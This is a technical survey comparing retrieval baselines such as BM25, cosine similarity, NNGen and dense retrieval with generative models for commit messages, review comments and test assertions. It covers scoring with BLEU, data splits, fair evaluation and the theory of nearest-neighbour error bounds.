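# Retrieval baselines for generative code models: how BM25 and nearest-neighbour lookup compare with generation

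## Code changes, generated text and the closest past example

Software developers write short texts about code, such as descriptions of a change, comments on a colleague's work and explanations of a function. Since about 2017 researchers have trained neural networks to write these texts, and more recently they have used general large language models. A retrieval baseline is a much simpler program that finds the past example most similar to the new input and returns the text stored with it, unchanged. Some retrieval baselines measure similarity by shared words, often with BM25, a ranking formula that gives rare words more weight. Others compare vectors computed by a neural network. Researchers compare these baselines with generative models, which produce their output one token (a word, part of a word or symbol) at a time, to find out how much generating new text improves on reusing old text.

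Liu, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation*, compared two automatic descriptions of a small change to a Java project. A developer had added a line to the build instructions that restricted FindBugs, a tool that scans Java programs for likely errors, to the project's main code, and had described the change as "run Findbugs on main only". A neural network produced "Add ultimateandroiduicomponent project in demoofui", which has nothing to do with the change. NNGen (Nearest Neighbor Generator), a retrieval baseline that Liu and colleagues built, found a training example in which someone had added the identical line, and copied its message, "Only run findbugs for main". They picked this case to explain why copying can succeed, so it doesn't show how often copying succeeds.

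### What goes in and what comes out

Version control software such as Git keeps a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit pairs a change with a short note by the developer, called the commit message. Git can display the change as a diff, which marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, and includes a few unchanged lines around them. In commit message generation, a system takes the diff as input and produces a message, which researchers compare with the developer's own message, called the reference. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning*, give an example in which `json.toString()` becomes `json.encode()`. The reference reads "Update API usage: JSON encode should call encode()". The diff shows the swap, but the reason for it, a change in how the programming interface is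 meant to work, is much harder to infer from those two lines.

Many teams also have a second developer read a change before it enters the main code and write review comments on it. Li, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, generate a comment from one block of changed lines and its surroundings. Other researchers use a whole function as input. Hong and Baik (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation*, show a Java function, `getArray`, whose reviewer wanted it to return the type `ReadOnlyArray` and added that the type it did return was internal. A generative model wrote "It should return ReadOnlyArray here" but left out the explanation. A retrieval baseline copied the comment on a related function, `getDictionary`. That comment made the same objection and included the remark about internal types, but it named the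 dictionary type throughout instead of the array type.

A method comment describes what a function does ("method" is the Java word for a function that belongs to a class). The input is finished code rather than a code change, and the output is a one- or two-sentence description. Researchers have used retrieval for this task too. Liu and colleagues mention a program by Wong and colleagues that reused descriptions of similar code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

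In test assertion generation, the output is code. A unit test runs a small part of a program and checks the result. Its opening lines, called the test prefix, bring the program into a certain state, and the assertion specifies what must then be true. *Revisiting and Improving Retrieval-Augmented Deep Assertion Generation* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the prefix creates two chart axes, hides one and compares them. The assertions check that the hidden axis is invisible and that the two axes are unequal. The input for this task is the prefix together with the method under test.

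### Training sets and test sets

Researchers evaluate these systems by splitting a collection of past examples into three sets. The model learns from the training set, a smaller validation set guides choices during training, and researchers hold back the test set for the final score. A retrieval baseline retrieves its answers from the training set, so it can use exactly the same examples as a model trained from scratch.

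Jiang, Armaly and McMillan built the collection behind the FindBugs case for *Automatically Generating Commit Messages from Diffs using Neural Machine Translation* (2017). They started with 2 million commits from the 1,000 most popular Java projects on GitHub. Limiting diffs to 100 tokens and messages to 30 left 75,000 commits. They then kept only messages that begin with a verb and its object, as in "delete a method", which left about 32,000. Liu and colleagues later removed a further 16 percent because a program had written the message or because it was uninformative, as in "update changelog".

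| Data set | Task | Examples | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Commit messages, Java | 32,208 | Random |
| Cleaned version by Liu and colleagues | Commit messages, Java | 27,144 | Same division, minus the noisy messages |
| MCMD | Commit messages, five languages | 2,250,000 | Random, by date, or by project |
| MCMD-New, by Wu and colleagues | Commit messages, ten languages | 365,191 | Random |
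| Tufano and colleagues, as used by Hong and Baik | Review comments, Java | 167,799 | About 80/10/10 |
| Data_old, described by Sun and colleagues | Test assertions, Java | 156,760 | 80/10/10 |
| Data_new, described by Sun and colleagues | Test assertions, Java | 265,420 | 80/10/10 |

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced MCMD in *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models* and split it in several ways. A random split can put one commit in the training set and another from the same project and week in the test set. A split by date keeps later commits out of the training set, and a split by project keeps each project entirely within one set. Li and colleagues split their review comments by project. The larger assertion dataset, Data_new, contains everything in Data_old plus 108,660 cases that earlier researchers dropped because the assertion contained words found neither in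 the input nor in the model's vocabulary.

### The generative models

The network in the FindBugs case is of the early, translation-style kind. Jiang and colleagues took software designed to translate between human languages and trained it to translate diffs into commit messages. The encoder processes the diff token by token and computes a vector for each token. The decoder produces the message one word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the words already produced and a weighted average of the encoder's vectors. The weights, called attention, change from step to step, so different parts of the diff can influence different words. Training took 38 hours on one graphics card. The decoder's vocabulary was the roughly 16,000 distinct tokens in the training messages, and it could not produce a name outside that list, even one that appeared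 in the diff.

Fine-tuned pretrained models came next. Researchers first train a network on a large body of code and text, with exercises such as restoring damaged passages, and then train it on examples of the task itself. Li and colleagues built CodeReviewer, which has 223 million parameters, from CodeT5, an existing model of code. They trained it on four more exercises with diffs and review comments, including predicting which lines carry a plus or minus sign, before fine-tuning it for particular tasks.

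A prompted large language model needs no training on the task. The user supplies an instruction, sometimes a few solved examples, and then the new diff. A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot, one with a single example is one-shot, and one with several is few-shot. Most of the commit-message work surveyed in *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling* (2026) uses zero-shot prompts. *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026) adds text from the project's issue reports to the diff. According to *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), neural networks and large language models now dominate the state of the art in commit message generation.

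Large language models are harder to compare with lookup because outsiders seldom know what their training data contained, and a test commit from a popular project may well have been in it. Wu and colleagues therefore built MCMD-New from commits made after January 1, 2022, since the training data of the ChatGPT model they tested ended in September 2021. This precaution worked for that model but doesn't rule out overlap with the training data of later models.

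### How researchers score the output

The usual score is BLEU-4, which came from machine translation. It measures how many short sequences of tokens the output shares with the reference. For each length n from one to four, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-token sequences that also occur in the reference. A repeated sequence counts only as often as the reference contains it. The score combines the four precisions:

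BLEU-4 = BP × exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄) / 4]

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. The exponential term is the fourth root of p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. The brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score of outputs shorter than their reference, because a very short output can reach high precision by leaving out anything uncertain. An output half as long as its reference keeps only 37 percent of its score. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

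Etemadi and Monperrus (2020), in *On the Relevance of Cross-project Learning with Nearest Neighbours*, found a median length of six words in a filtered set of commit messages. Their example is "Remove fonts from sysui package.", which counts the full stop as a word. If a model writes "Remove images from sysui package." instead, five of its six tokens match, as do three of its five pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three sequences of four. The product 5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3 is 1/12, and its fourth root is 0.537. The lengths are equal, so the brevity penalty (BP) is 1 and the BLEU score is 53.7, even though the message is false because the commit removed fonts, not images.

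The copied message in the FindBugs case scores worse. If capitalisation is ignored, it shares four of its five words and one two-word sequence with the reference, but no three-word sequence. This makes p₃ zero, so the whole score is zero. The same message scores 40.4 on a variant described by Tao and colleagues, which converts everything to lower case and adds one to the numerator and denominator of each fraction after p₁. Jiang and colleagues avoid most such zeros by adding up the counts over the entire test set before calculating BLEU. BLEU scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same variant on the same data.

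Exact match is a stricter and simpler measure that gives the share of outputs identical to the reference. It suits assertions because small differences can change what a test checks. ATLAS, the first neural assertion generator, reached an exact match of 31.42 percent in *On Learning Meaningful Assert Statements for Unit Test Cases* (2020).

Studies also use three other measures. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that the output and reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. METEOR combines the share of the output's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the output. Embedding similarity compares vectors that a neural network computes from the two texts, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, so it can give credit for a paraphrase. As an example for human raters, Jiang and colleagues recommended a similarity of 6 out of 7 for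 "Added X to readme" and "edit readme", although the messages share only one word. *CommitBench* (2024) points out that a commit can have many valid messages, while the data set supplies only one.

### Scoring like lookup and working by lookup

NNGen, which copies old messages, beat the translation-style network on BLEU over the whole of Jiang and colleagues' test set, including the FindBugs case. It is therefore unclear what the network had learned about composing new messages. From the start, Jiang and colleagues had expected it to write messages for new commits based on their similarity to older ones, and they disclaimed any insight into completely new types of change.

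The literature does not always separate a weak result about scores from a strong claim about mechanism. The weak result is that the model scores no better than lookup, which reuses a stored answer without adapting it. Liu and colleagues report this when they call the network "still no better than a nearest-neighbor-based recommender". The strong claim is that the model itself works by lookup, so its output is in effect a stored message retrieved by a similar diff. Van Hal, Post and Wendel (2019) come close to this claim in *Generating Commit Messages from Git Diffs*, where they write that current models "perform well by memorizing certain constructs". They based this on a large fall in score after they prepared the data more strictly. That evidence seems thin, because stricter preparation can take easy cases out of the test set and useful examples out of the training set, and either would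 hurt both a model that composes and one that memorizes. Liu and colleagues saw a similar fall after cleaning their own data, and they name the smaller data set as a possible cause.

Equal scores cannot establish the strong claim. If a network and a copying program each get 30 of 100 test cases right, they may have succeeded on the same 30 cases or on two sets with no overlap. A lower score for the network would not refute the claim either, because the network could work by lookup but use a worse measure of similarity than the baseline. Even an output that matches a training message word for word is ambiguous when the message is a stock phrase that anyone might write, such as "update changelog".

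Liu and colleagues examined 71 good messages from the network and found a nearly identical training message, attached to a similar diff, for 70 of them. In a separate comparison on 200 commits, human raters preferred the network's message to NNGen's in 30 cases, but both messages were poor in 20 of those. Nine of the other ten network messages matched training messages except for capitalization. This is consistent with the network acting as a lookup that sometimes finds a better neighbour than NNGen does.

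The tenth does not fit. A developer had changed a version number from "1.3.8-SNAPSHOT" to "1.3.8" in HikariCP, a Java library for database connections, and described this as preparing release 1.3.8. The network wrote "Prepare release HikariCP - 1.3.9", which has the wrong number even though the right one was in the diff. Liu and colleagues did not find that message in the training set, but they did find others of the same form, such as one for release 1.3.2. The network had filled a familiar pattern with a different number, which a program that only copies whole messages cannot do.

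## How a retrieval baseline is built

A retrieval baseline copies the message of the training diff most similar to the new diff, called its nearest neighbour. To find it, the program splits all the diffs into tokens and stores the training diffs in an index that lists which diffs contain each token. It then computes a similarity score between the new diff and the stored ones, using the index so it can skip those that share no tokens with it, and picks the diff with the highest score. None of this requires training, but the choices made at each step can change which message the program copies.

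### Splitting diffs into tokens

In the FindBugs case, the new diff adds the line `sourceSets = [sourceSets.main]`, and the unchanged lines around it include the name `findbugsMain`. The nearest neighbour adds the same line near the names `findbugs` and `FindBugs`. A program that compares tokens exactly as written treats these three names as unrelated words. Liu and colleagues note that Jiang and colleagues had kept capital letters and left compound names whole in the data NNGen used.

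Other researchers split names at capital letters and underscores and convert everything to lower case. *Yet Another Combination of IR- and Neural-based Comment Generation* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2021) used a collection of Java functions prepared this way. Splitting turns `findbugsMain` into "findbugs" and "main", so the first part matches the name `findbugs` in the other diff. But it also turns `FindBugs` into "find" and "bugs", which match nothing.

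The collection Huang and colleagues used contains no symbols either. This matters little for finished functions, but in a diff the plus and minus signs show the direction of the change. Without them, a change from `json.toString()` to `json.encode()` has the same tokens as the opposite change. Keeping the signs as separate tokens doesn't help if the program uses a bag of words, which records how often each token occurs and ignores order. Each change has one minus sign and one plus sign, so their bags are identical. A baseline can avoid this by attaching the sign to every token on its line, so that "+encode" and "-encode" count as different tokens.

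### Cosine and Jaccard similarity

A bag of words turns each diff into a vector, a list of numbers with one count for each distinct token. Cosine similarity compares two such vectors:

cos(A, B) = Σ aₜbₜ / (√Σ aₜ² × √Σ bₜ²)

Here aₜ and bₜ are the number of times token t occurs in diffs A and B, and each sum runs over all tokens. Dividing by the vector lengths keeps a long diff from scoring higher just because it has more tokens. Because counts are never negative, the result lies between 0 (no shared tokens) and 1 (the same tokens in the same proportions).

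Jaccard similarity ignores the counts and compares the sets of distinct tokens. It divides the number of tokens that occur in both diffs by the number that occur in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

As an example, we can compare the words in the two FindBugs diffs, ignoring numbers, punctuation and the header line that gives the position of the change. With names left whole, the diffs share 2 of their 14 distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.14. The shared words are `sourceSets`, which occurs twice in each diff, and `main`, which occurs once in each. The products of their counts add up to 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and the squares of all the word counts add up to 11 for each diff, so the cosine similarity is 5/11, or 0.45. Splitting names and ignoring capitals raises the Jaccard similarity to 0.21 and the cosine similarity to 0.58.

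That neighbour has the right answer despite its modest scores, but a much closer neighbour can have the wrong one. Huang and colleagues show two Java functions named `setEnabled` that differ in a single line. With names split and symbols removed, their cosine similarity is 0.95 and their Jaccard similarity is 0.78. Yet the stored comment, "set to true if component enabled", shares only the word "set" with the reference for the new function, "set the value displayer active inactive".

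The bag can contain items other than words. *GitCF* (2026) applies the cosine formula to commits, using vectors with one position for each program element in the project. It looks for past commits that modified similar elements to suggest places a developer may have forgotten to change. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for Architecture Violations* (2023) compares file paths with Jaccard similarity, and review comments with both Jaccard and cosine similarity, to find a suitable reviewer.

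### BM25

With plain counts, cosine similarity treats a shared `import` like a shared `findbugs`, although `import` appears in a large share of Java changes and says little about what they do. BM25 gives rare tokens more weight. For a new diff Q and a stored diff D, the score is

BM25(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / [f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/Lₐᵥ)]

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The sum runs over the tokens t of the new diff. Here f is the number of times t occurs in the stored diff, L is the length of the stored diff in tokens, and Lₐᵥ is the average length of all stored diffs. N is the number of stored diffs, and n is the number that contain t. Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare tokens more weight.

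Suppose 4 of 1,000 training diffs contain "findbugs" and 600 contain "import". The weight of "findbugs" is ln(1 + 996.5/4.5), or 5.40, and the weight of "import" is ln(1 + 400.5/600.5), or 0.51. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps the weight positive. Without it, "import" would have a weight of −0.41, and a diff would score lower for sharing that word.

In this example, k₁ is 1.5, b is 0.75, and the new diff contains each word once. A stored diff of average length that contains "findbugs" once scores 5.40 × 2.5/2.5 = 5.40. One that contains "import" five times scores 0.51 × 12.5/6.5 = 0.98. More repetition would add little, because the fraction cannot exceed k₁ + 1 = 2.5, which limits the score from "import" to 1.28.

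The parameter k₁ controls how quickly the gain in score from repeating a token levels off. At k₁ = 0 only the token's presence matters, and at very high values the score grows almost in proportion to the count. The parameter b controls how strongly the score is corrected for length, from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction).

Recent papers use quite different values. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeGrep*, keep k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75, the defaults of the Python library rank_bm25. Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Opt*, use k₁ = 1.0 and b = 0.3, following earlier work on code retrieval. In the example, the two settings give these scores:

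| Shared word in the stored diff | k₁ = 1.5, b = 0.75 | k₁ = 1.0, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| "findbugs" once, average length | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| "findbugs" once, half the average length | 6.97 | 5.84 |
| "findbugs" once, twice the average length | 3.73 | 4.70 |
| "findbugs" twice, average length | 7.72 | 7.21 |
| "import" five times, average length | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Matching the rare word scores higher under both settings, but the lower b penalises long diffs far less. BM25 has no fixed maximum, unlike cosine and Jaccard similarity. A score of 20 may be excellent for a short diff and poor for a long one, so we can use the scores to rank candidates for one diff, but not to tell which of two diffs has the better neighbour.

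In *Retrieve and Refine*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2020) used BM25 to search more than 1.9 million Java functions for the one closest to a new function. They ran it in Lucene, an open-source search engine, with the default settings (k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75). In one example, the new function's reference comment is "wake up at most one thread sleeping on this condition variable". The search found a function called `wakeAll`, whose comment is "wake up all threads sleeping on this condition variable". The retrieved comment has the right unusual wording but the wrong number of threads. Wei and colleagues passed such comments to a neural network for correction. Huang and colleagues used the same search but returned the retrieved comment unchanged when a trained classifier classified the two functions as similar enough.

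### NNGen and CommentFinder

NNGen first computes the cosine similarity between the new diff's bag of words and that of every training diff, and keeps the five most similar diffs. It then calculates the BLEU-4 score between the new diff and each of the five, and copies the message of the highest-scoring one. BLEU here compares two input diffs, so NNGen does not use the reference message to choose. Liu and colleagues added the BLEU step because BLEU takes word order into account, and limited it to five candidates because BLEU is slow to compute. NNGen needed only 30 seconds on an ordinary processor for the 3,000 diffs in Jiang and colleagues' test set.

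The second step can partly repair the loss of direction. Suppose the candidates for the `json` change include an identical diff and its opposite, each with one removed and one added line. Cosine similarity is 1 for both. If every punctuation mark counts as a token, BLEU-4 is 100 for the identical diff and 90 for the opposite one, which shares with the `json` change all sequences of one to three tokens and six of the nine sequences of four. NNGen would therefore choose the identical diff. But if the training set held only the opposite change, the score of 90 would not show that its message was wrong.

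CommentFinder, a retrieval baseline from 2022, suggests review comments. It represents the full text of every changed function in the training set as a bag of words, uses cosine similarity to find those closest to the new function, and returns the comments that reviewers wrote on them. According to *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a later baseline switched to BM25 and added file paths and import statements to the text of each function. Two functions can then match because they belong to the same part of a project or use the same libraries, even if their code differs.

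### Dense and hybrid retrieval

Dense retrieval replaces word counts with vectors computed by a neural encoder. Because the encoder is trained on large amounts of code, it can place two functions close together even when they use different names. Hong and Baik use UniXcoder, a pretrained model of code, to find examples for review comments. They run each of the 134,239 training functions through it once and store the resulting vector with the function and its comment. They encode a new function the same way, then compute the inner product of its vector with every stored one by multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding up the results. The functions with the highest values are the nearest neighbours.

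Hong and Baik give the retrieved examples to a generative model, whereas a retrieval baseline would simply return the top comment. They train the generative model but leave the encoder, UniXcoder, fixed because changing it would force them to recompute all the stored vectors.

The inner product equals cosine similarity only if every vector has length one. Otherwise a stored function can score highly because its vector is long, even if it points in a somewhat different direction. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRaCMG*, avoid this by scaling all vectors to length one. Encoders can also process only a limited amount of text. CodeBERT, an older model of code, accepts 512 tokens, while the median diff in the collection Xiong and colleagues used has 769. They therefore preferred a Jina AI encoder that accepts 8,192. *Automating Modern Code Review Processes With Code Similarity Measurement*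 compares four ways of computing vectors under three measures of distance or similarity.

A baseline can also combine word matching with dense retrieval. Xiong and colleagues calculate a BM25 score and a cosine similarity between Jina vectors for each candidate, put the two on a common scale, and weight them equally. Without rescaling, the BM25 scores, which have no upper limit, would outweigh the cosine values.

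To test the weights, Xiong and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, the new diff from each of 1,000 commits, along with the best retrieved diff and its message. They then scored the message the model wrote, so the results reflect retrieval only indirectly. BM25 alone, Jina vectors alone and every mixture reached BLEU scores between 17.3 and 17.7, while CodeBERT vectors alone reached 16.9. They conclude that mixtures mostly do better, but the differences seem too small to support this. Two runs used BM25 alone, one listed under each encoder, although neither encoder had any influence. Those runs scored 17.63 and 17.43, a gap about as large as most of the differences between methods.

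### BM25 for finding files

Much of the current work on BM25 and code uses it to find files for coding agents, which are language models that edit a project by running commands. An agent must find the right files before it can change them. The query is usually a description of a problem in ordinary language, and BM25 returns source files for the agent to read. Because BM25 doesn't supply the answer itself, these results don't measure how well copying works.

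Chen and colleagues gave an agent the two files that BM25 ranked highest for each of 500 real software problems. The agent solved 25.2 percent of the problems with the files and 25.8 percent without them, and it used 21 percent more tokens on the problems it solved when it had the files. In a separate retrieval test, only 37.5 percent of the files that BM25 picked were relevant. Chen and colleagues' tokenizer keeps letters, digits, underscores, dots and slashes, which suits source files but would delete the plus and minus signs from a diff. Sarıkayak and colleagues use BM25 to choose files for models that must make code run faster, and compare this with giving the models the files that the human expert changed.

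The most detailed comparison of BM25 with embeddings (the vectors used in dense retrieval) is also about finding files. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 1,265 descriptions of changes to ten Python projects. It scored the rankings from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant files near the top of the first ten. On carefully written problem descriptions, embeddings led by 0.121 when both methods searched 1,000-character pieces. The lead fell to 0.034 when BM25 searched whole files. On developers' own descriptions of their changes, embeddings kept a lead of 0.059 to 0.125.

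Most of that remaining lead came from descriptions that lacked the rare words in the code. When a language model added likely names from the code to each description, BM25 matched or beat the embeddings in all four groups of queries. A retrieval baseline for commit messages compares diffs with diffs, which both already contain code vocabulary. This probably makes BM25 more competitive there than in file search, though Xue and colleagues did not test this.

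They also combined the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each item by summing 1/(c + rank) over both lists, where c is a constant, often 60. The method uses only ranks, so the BM25 and embedding scores don't need a common scale. On 539 queries set aside for a final test, the combination scored 0.551, compared with 0.533 for embeddings alone and 0.432 for BM25 alone.

### Using more than one neighbour

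The number of neighbours a program retrieves is usually written k (unrelated to k₁ in BM25). When the answers are numbers, the program can average those of the k closest examples. Commit messages can't be averaged, so k has to mean something else when the answers are commit messages.

NNGen passes k = 5 candidates to the BLEU comparison but returns only one message. CommentFinder can offer a reviewer ten comments, and an evaluation then counts a success if any of them is identical to the reference. This suits a tool that lets people choose, but a generative model must then be allowed ten attempts as well. It can produce them by beam search, which keeps several partial outputs in parallel and returns the most probable ones. The number of attempts can change the size of a result. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* gives CommentFinder's lead over a neural model in exact match as 32 percent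 with one suggestion and 51 percent with ten.

An oracle best-of-k score uses the reference to pick the best of k candidates. No real tool could do this, since the reference is the text it is supposed to supply. The score shows whether the candidates include a suitable answer, and it rises with k even if the ranking is poor. For example, ten independent guesses that each have a 5 percent chance of being right will include a correct one about 40 percent of the time.

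Picking the right candidate without the reference can be very hard. In Xue and colleagues' final test, an oracle that chose among BM25, embeddings and their combination for each query gained 0.077 over always using the combination. The best program they built to make this choice gained 0.005.

### What makes the comparison fair

A retrieval baseline should search the same examples that the generative model learned from, as NNGen does. This is harder with a pretrained model, which has also learned from data outside the training set. That extra data may explain why a baseline loses to such a model, and a baseline that wins has done so with less data. Both systems should also receive the same information about the new case. A baseline that uses file paths and import statements has an advantage over a model that sees only the function.

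Researchers must also decide whether the baseline may search the project that the new diff comes from. Xiong and colleagues search only that project, because developers normally consult their own project's history and its messages share a style. Huang and colleagues use data split by project, so the baseline can copy only from other projects. The first setting resembles everyday use in an established project and the second resembles the start of a new one, so their scores aren't interchangeable.

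In everyday use, a retrieval baseline can search only earlier commits. A random data split ignores this, and so does a search limited to one project unless it also has a cut-off date. This matters when developers apply the same change to several versions of a program, because the baseline can retrieve the later copy's message for the earlier one. A generative model trained on the same random split also benefits from later commits, so the comparison may still be fair even though both scores are too high.

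The new diff itself must not be among the stored examples. This is easy with separate training and test sets, but harder when researchers retrieve neighbours for the training examples themselves or draw queries and stored examples from one collection. Wei and colleagues take the second-ranked function during training, and Hong and Baik discard the top one. Both rules assume that an example always ranks first in a search for itself. Neither BM25 nor the inner product of vectors with different lengths guarantees this. In the table above, BM25 scores a diff that contains "findbugs" twice higher than one that contains it once, even though the new diff contains it only once. Xiong and colleagues check whether the retrieved diff is identical to the new one and, if so, take the next. That check works whatever the ranking, but it also rejects an earlier commit that made the same change. Excluding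 the example by its commit identifier avoids both problems.

Finally, the baseline deserves as much tuning as the model. Researchers usually choose a network's settings on the validation set, and they can choose k₁, b and the tokenizer there too. Chen and colleagues left BM25 at its defaults to avoid fitting it to their evaluation set, but a separate validation set would have allowed tuning without that risk. Xue and colleagues chose BM25's text length on their evaluation queries, and they acknowledge that this favours BM25. Their results suggest that tuning k₁ and b may not be enough, since most of the embeddings' lead on the carefully written descriptions disappeared when BM25 searched whole files.

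## Why copying the closest example can score well

A retrieval baseline can succeed only if the training set contains a suitable answer and the similarity measure leads to it. Both are more likely in software than one might expect, because developers often repeat themselves.

### How repetitive code is

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, measured this repetition with n-gram models. Such a model estimates the probability of the next token from the n − 1 tokens before it, mainly by counting how often each sequence occurs in the training text. After `for(i=0;i<10`, for example, `;i++){` is very likely. They trained models on 90 percent of a text and calculated the cross-entropy on the other 10 percent:

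H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | preceding tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in the held-back text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A cross-entropy of H bits corresponds to a choice among 2ᴴ equally likely tokens.

For English, the cross-entropy fell from about 10 bits when the model ignored context to just under 8 bits with sequences of ten tokens. For ten Java projects it was much lower, under 2 bits in some cases. In those cases, predicting the next token was no harder than choosing among four equally likely tokens, compared with roughly 250 for English. Most of the fall came with the first two or three tokens of context.

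To check whether these figures reflected little more than Java's predictable brackets and keywords, Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each project and tested it on the other nine. A model that had learned only Java's grammar should do equally well on every project, but cross-entropy was always lower within a project than between projects. The journal version of *On the Naturalness of Software* reports a similar pattern for groups of Ubuntu programs, with cross-entropy of 3 to 4.5 bits within a group, such as mail or graphics programs, and 5 to 5.5 bits between groups. The figures within projects are probably somewhat too low, because the held-back lines could come from the same files as the training lines. Still, a retrieval baseline should benefit from searching the new diff's own project, which a random split usually allows.

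This supports copying only indirectly. An n-gram model is itself a generative model, and predictable text is easier for any model to generate. Copying needs whole examples to recur, not just sequences of three or four tokens.

### Copied files and similar diffs

Whole files recur on a very large scale. *DéjàVu* (Lopes et al., 2017) examined 4.5 million GitHub projects, excluding forks (copies made with GitHub's own copying function), and found only 85 million distinct files. The per-language file counts in Lopes's *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub* add up to about 430 million, so roughly 80 percent of the files were surplus copies.

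| Language | Files | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 73 million | 40% |
| C and C++ | 62 million | 73% |
| Python | 33 million | 71% |
| JavaScript | 262 million | 94% |

JavaScript accounts for about seven in ten of the surplus copies. Java, the language of most data sets in this field, has the lowest rate of duplication. File counts are also a poor measure of how often developers make the same change, because a thousand projects that each store the same library add a thousand identical files without anyone repeating any work. However, *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication* (2018) points out that duplicates shared by the training and test sets can inflate a model's score.

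To measure how much diffs repeat, Liu and colleagues took each of the 3,000 test diffs in Jiang and colleagues' collection and found the training diff with the highest cosine similarity to it. In most cases the similarity was above 0.7. They got much the same result when they shuffled all 32,208 commits and used each tenth in turn as the test set, so the original split did not make copying unusually easy.

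More than 70 percent of the changes in the collection affect something other than program code, and a single bot wrote 12.8 percent of the test messages, changing only the file name each time. The limit of 100 tokens per diff probably also favours small, routine changes. High similarity doesn't guarantee a suitable message, as with the two `setEnabled` functions.

### The Cover and Hart bound

In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart studied nearest-neighbour copying in classification, where each answer is one of a fixed set of labels. They proved that, with unlimited training data, copying the nearest neighbour's label makes at most about twice as many errors as the best possible rule.

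Suppose the task is to label commits as bug fixes or other changes, and η(x) is the probability that a commit with diff x is a bug fix. The best rule chooses the likelier label and is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η). The average of this over all diffs is the Bayes error, R*. With enough data, the nearest neighbour is so similar to the new diff that its η is practically the same. The two labels are then like two tosses of one biased coin, and copying fails when the tosses differ, which has probability 2η(1 − η). The average gives the error of copying, R₁:

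R₁ = E[2η(X)(1 − η(X))] ≤ 2R*(1 − R*) ≤ 2R*

If η is 0.9 for every diff, the best rule is wrong 10 percent of the time and copying is wrong 18 percent. If the diff always determines the label, both error rates are zero.

The proof assumes that the new example and the stored ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Commits from one project are not independent, and a split by date can change the distribution. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, notes that Cover and Hart also needed η to be continuous almost everywhere, so that close inputs normally have close probabilities. Devroye proved the bound without that condition for fixed-length vectors under straight-line distance. For other distances, Pestov (2025), in *Universal Consistency of the k-NN Rule in Metric Spaces and Nagata Dimension*, showed that the bound holds for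 every distribution if and only if the distance satisfies a form of finite dimensionality.

Cosine similarity over a fixed vocabulary meets Devroye's conditions, because once all vectors have length one, the vector with the highest cosine is also the nearest. BM25 is not a distance, since the score of diff A against diff B can differ from the score of B against A. But even with cosine similarity, R* is the lowest error for a rule that uses only the bag of words. The change from `json.toString()` to `json.encode()` and its reverse have identical bags, so no amount of data can separate them. Twice R* may therefore be a high error rate.

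Unlimited data is also a much stronger assumption than it sounds. There are only finitely many diffs of up to 100 tokens over a fixed vocabulary, so in the limit every diff that can occur has occurred already, and the nearest neighbour is an identical diff. For a training set of m examples with d dimensions, Cesa-Bianchi (2024), in *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor*, derives this bound:

Expected error ≤ 2R* + 4c × √d × m^(−1/(d+1))

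The constant c limits how quickly η can change with distance, and every coordinate must lie between −1 and 1. If c = 1 and m = 26,000, about the size of Jiang and colleagues' training set, the added term is 0.025 in one dimension, 0.19 in two and 5.0 in ten. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out in ten dimensions, and halving the added term there would take 2,048 times as much data. A bag of words has one dimension for every distinct token.

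These are worst cases, and real diffs may cluster so that close neighbours are far more common. Yang and Zhang (2023) show in *Two Phases of Scaling Laws for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* that the classifier's error can fall quickly at first as data grows, then more slowly in a second phase, where the error depends exponentially on the number of dimensions.

### From labels to sentences

The same diff can have many possible commit messages, unlike a classification problem with two labels. Suppose the most likely message for a diff has a probability of 10 percent and ninety others have 1 percent each. The best rule for exact match is to always write the most likely message, which is right 10 percent of the time. Copying the message that another developer wrote for an identical diff is right with probability 0.1² + 90 × 0.01², or 1.9 percent. The error rates, 90 and 98.1 percent, are well within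 a factor of two, yet the best rule gets about five times as many messages right. Once the lowest possible error exceeds 50 percent, twice that error exceeds 100 percent, so the factor-of-two bound no longer limits the error from copying.

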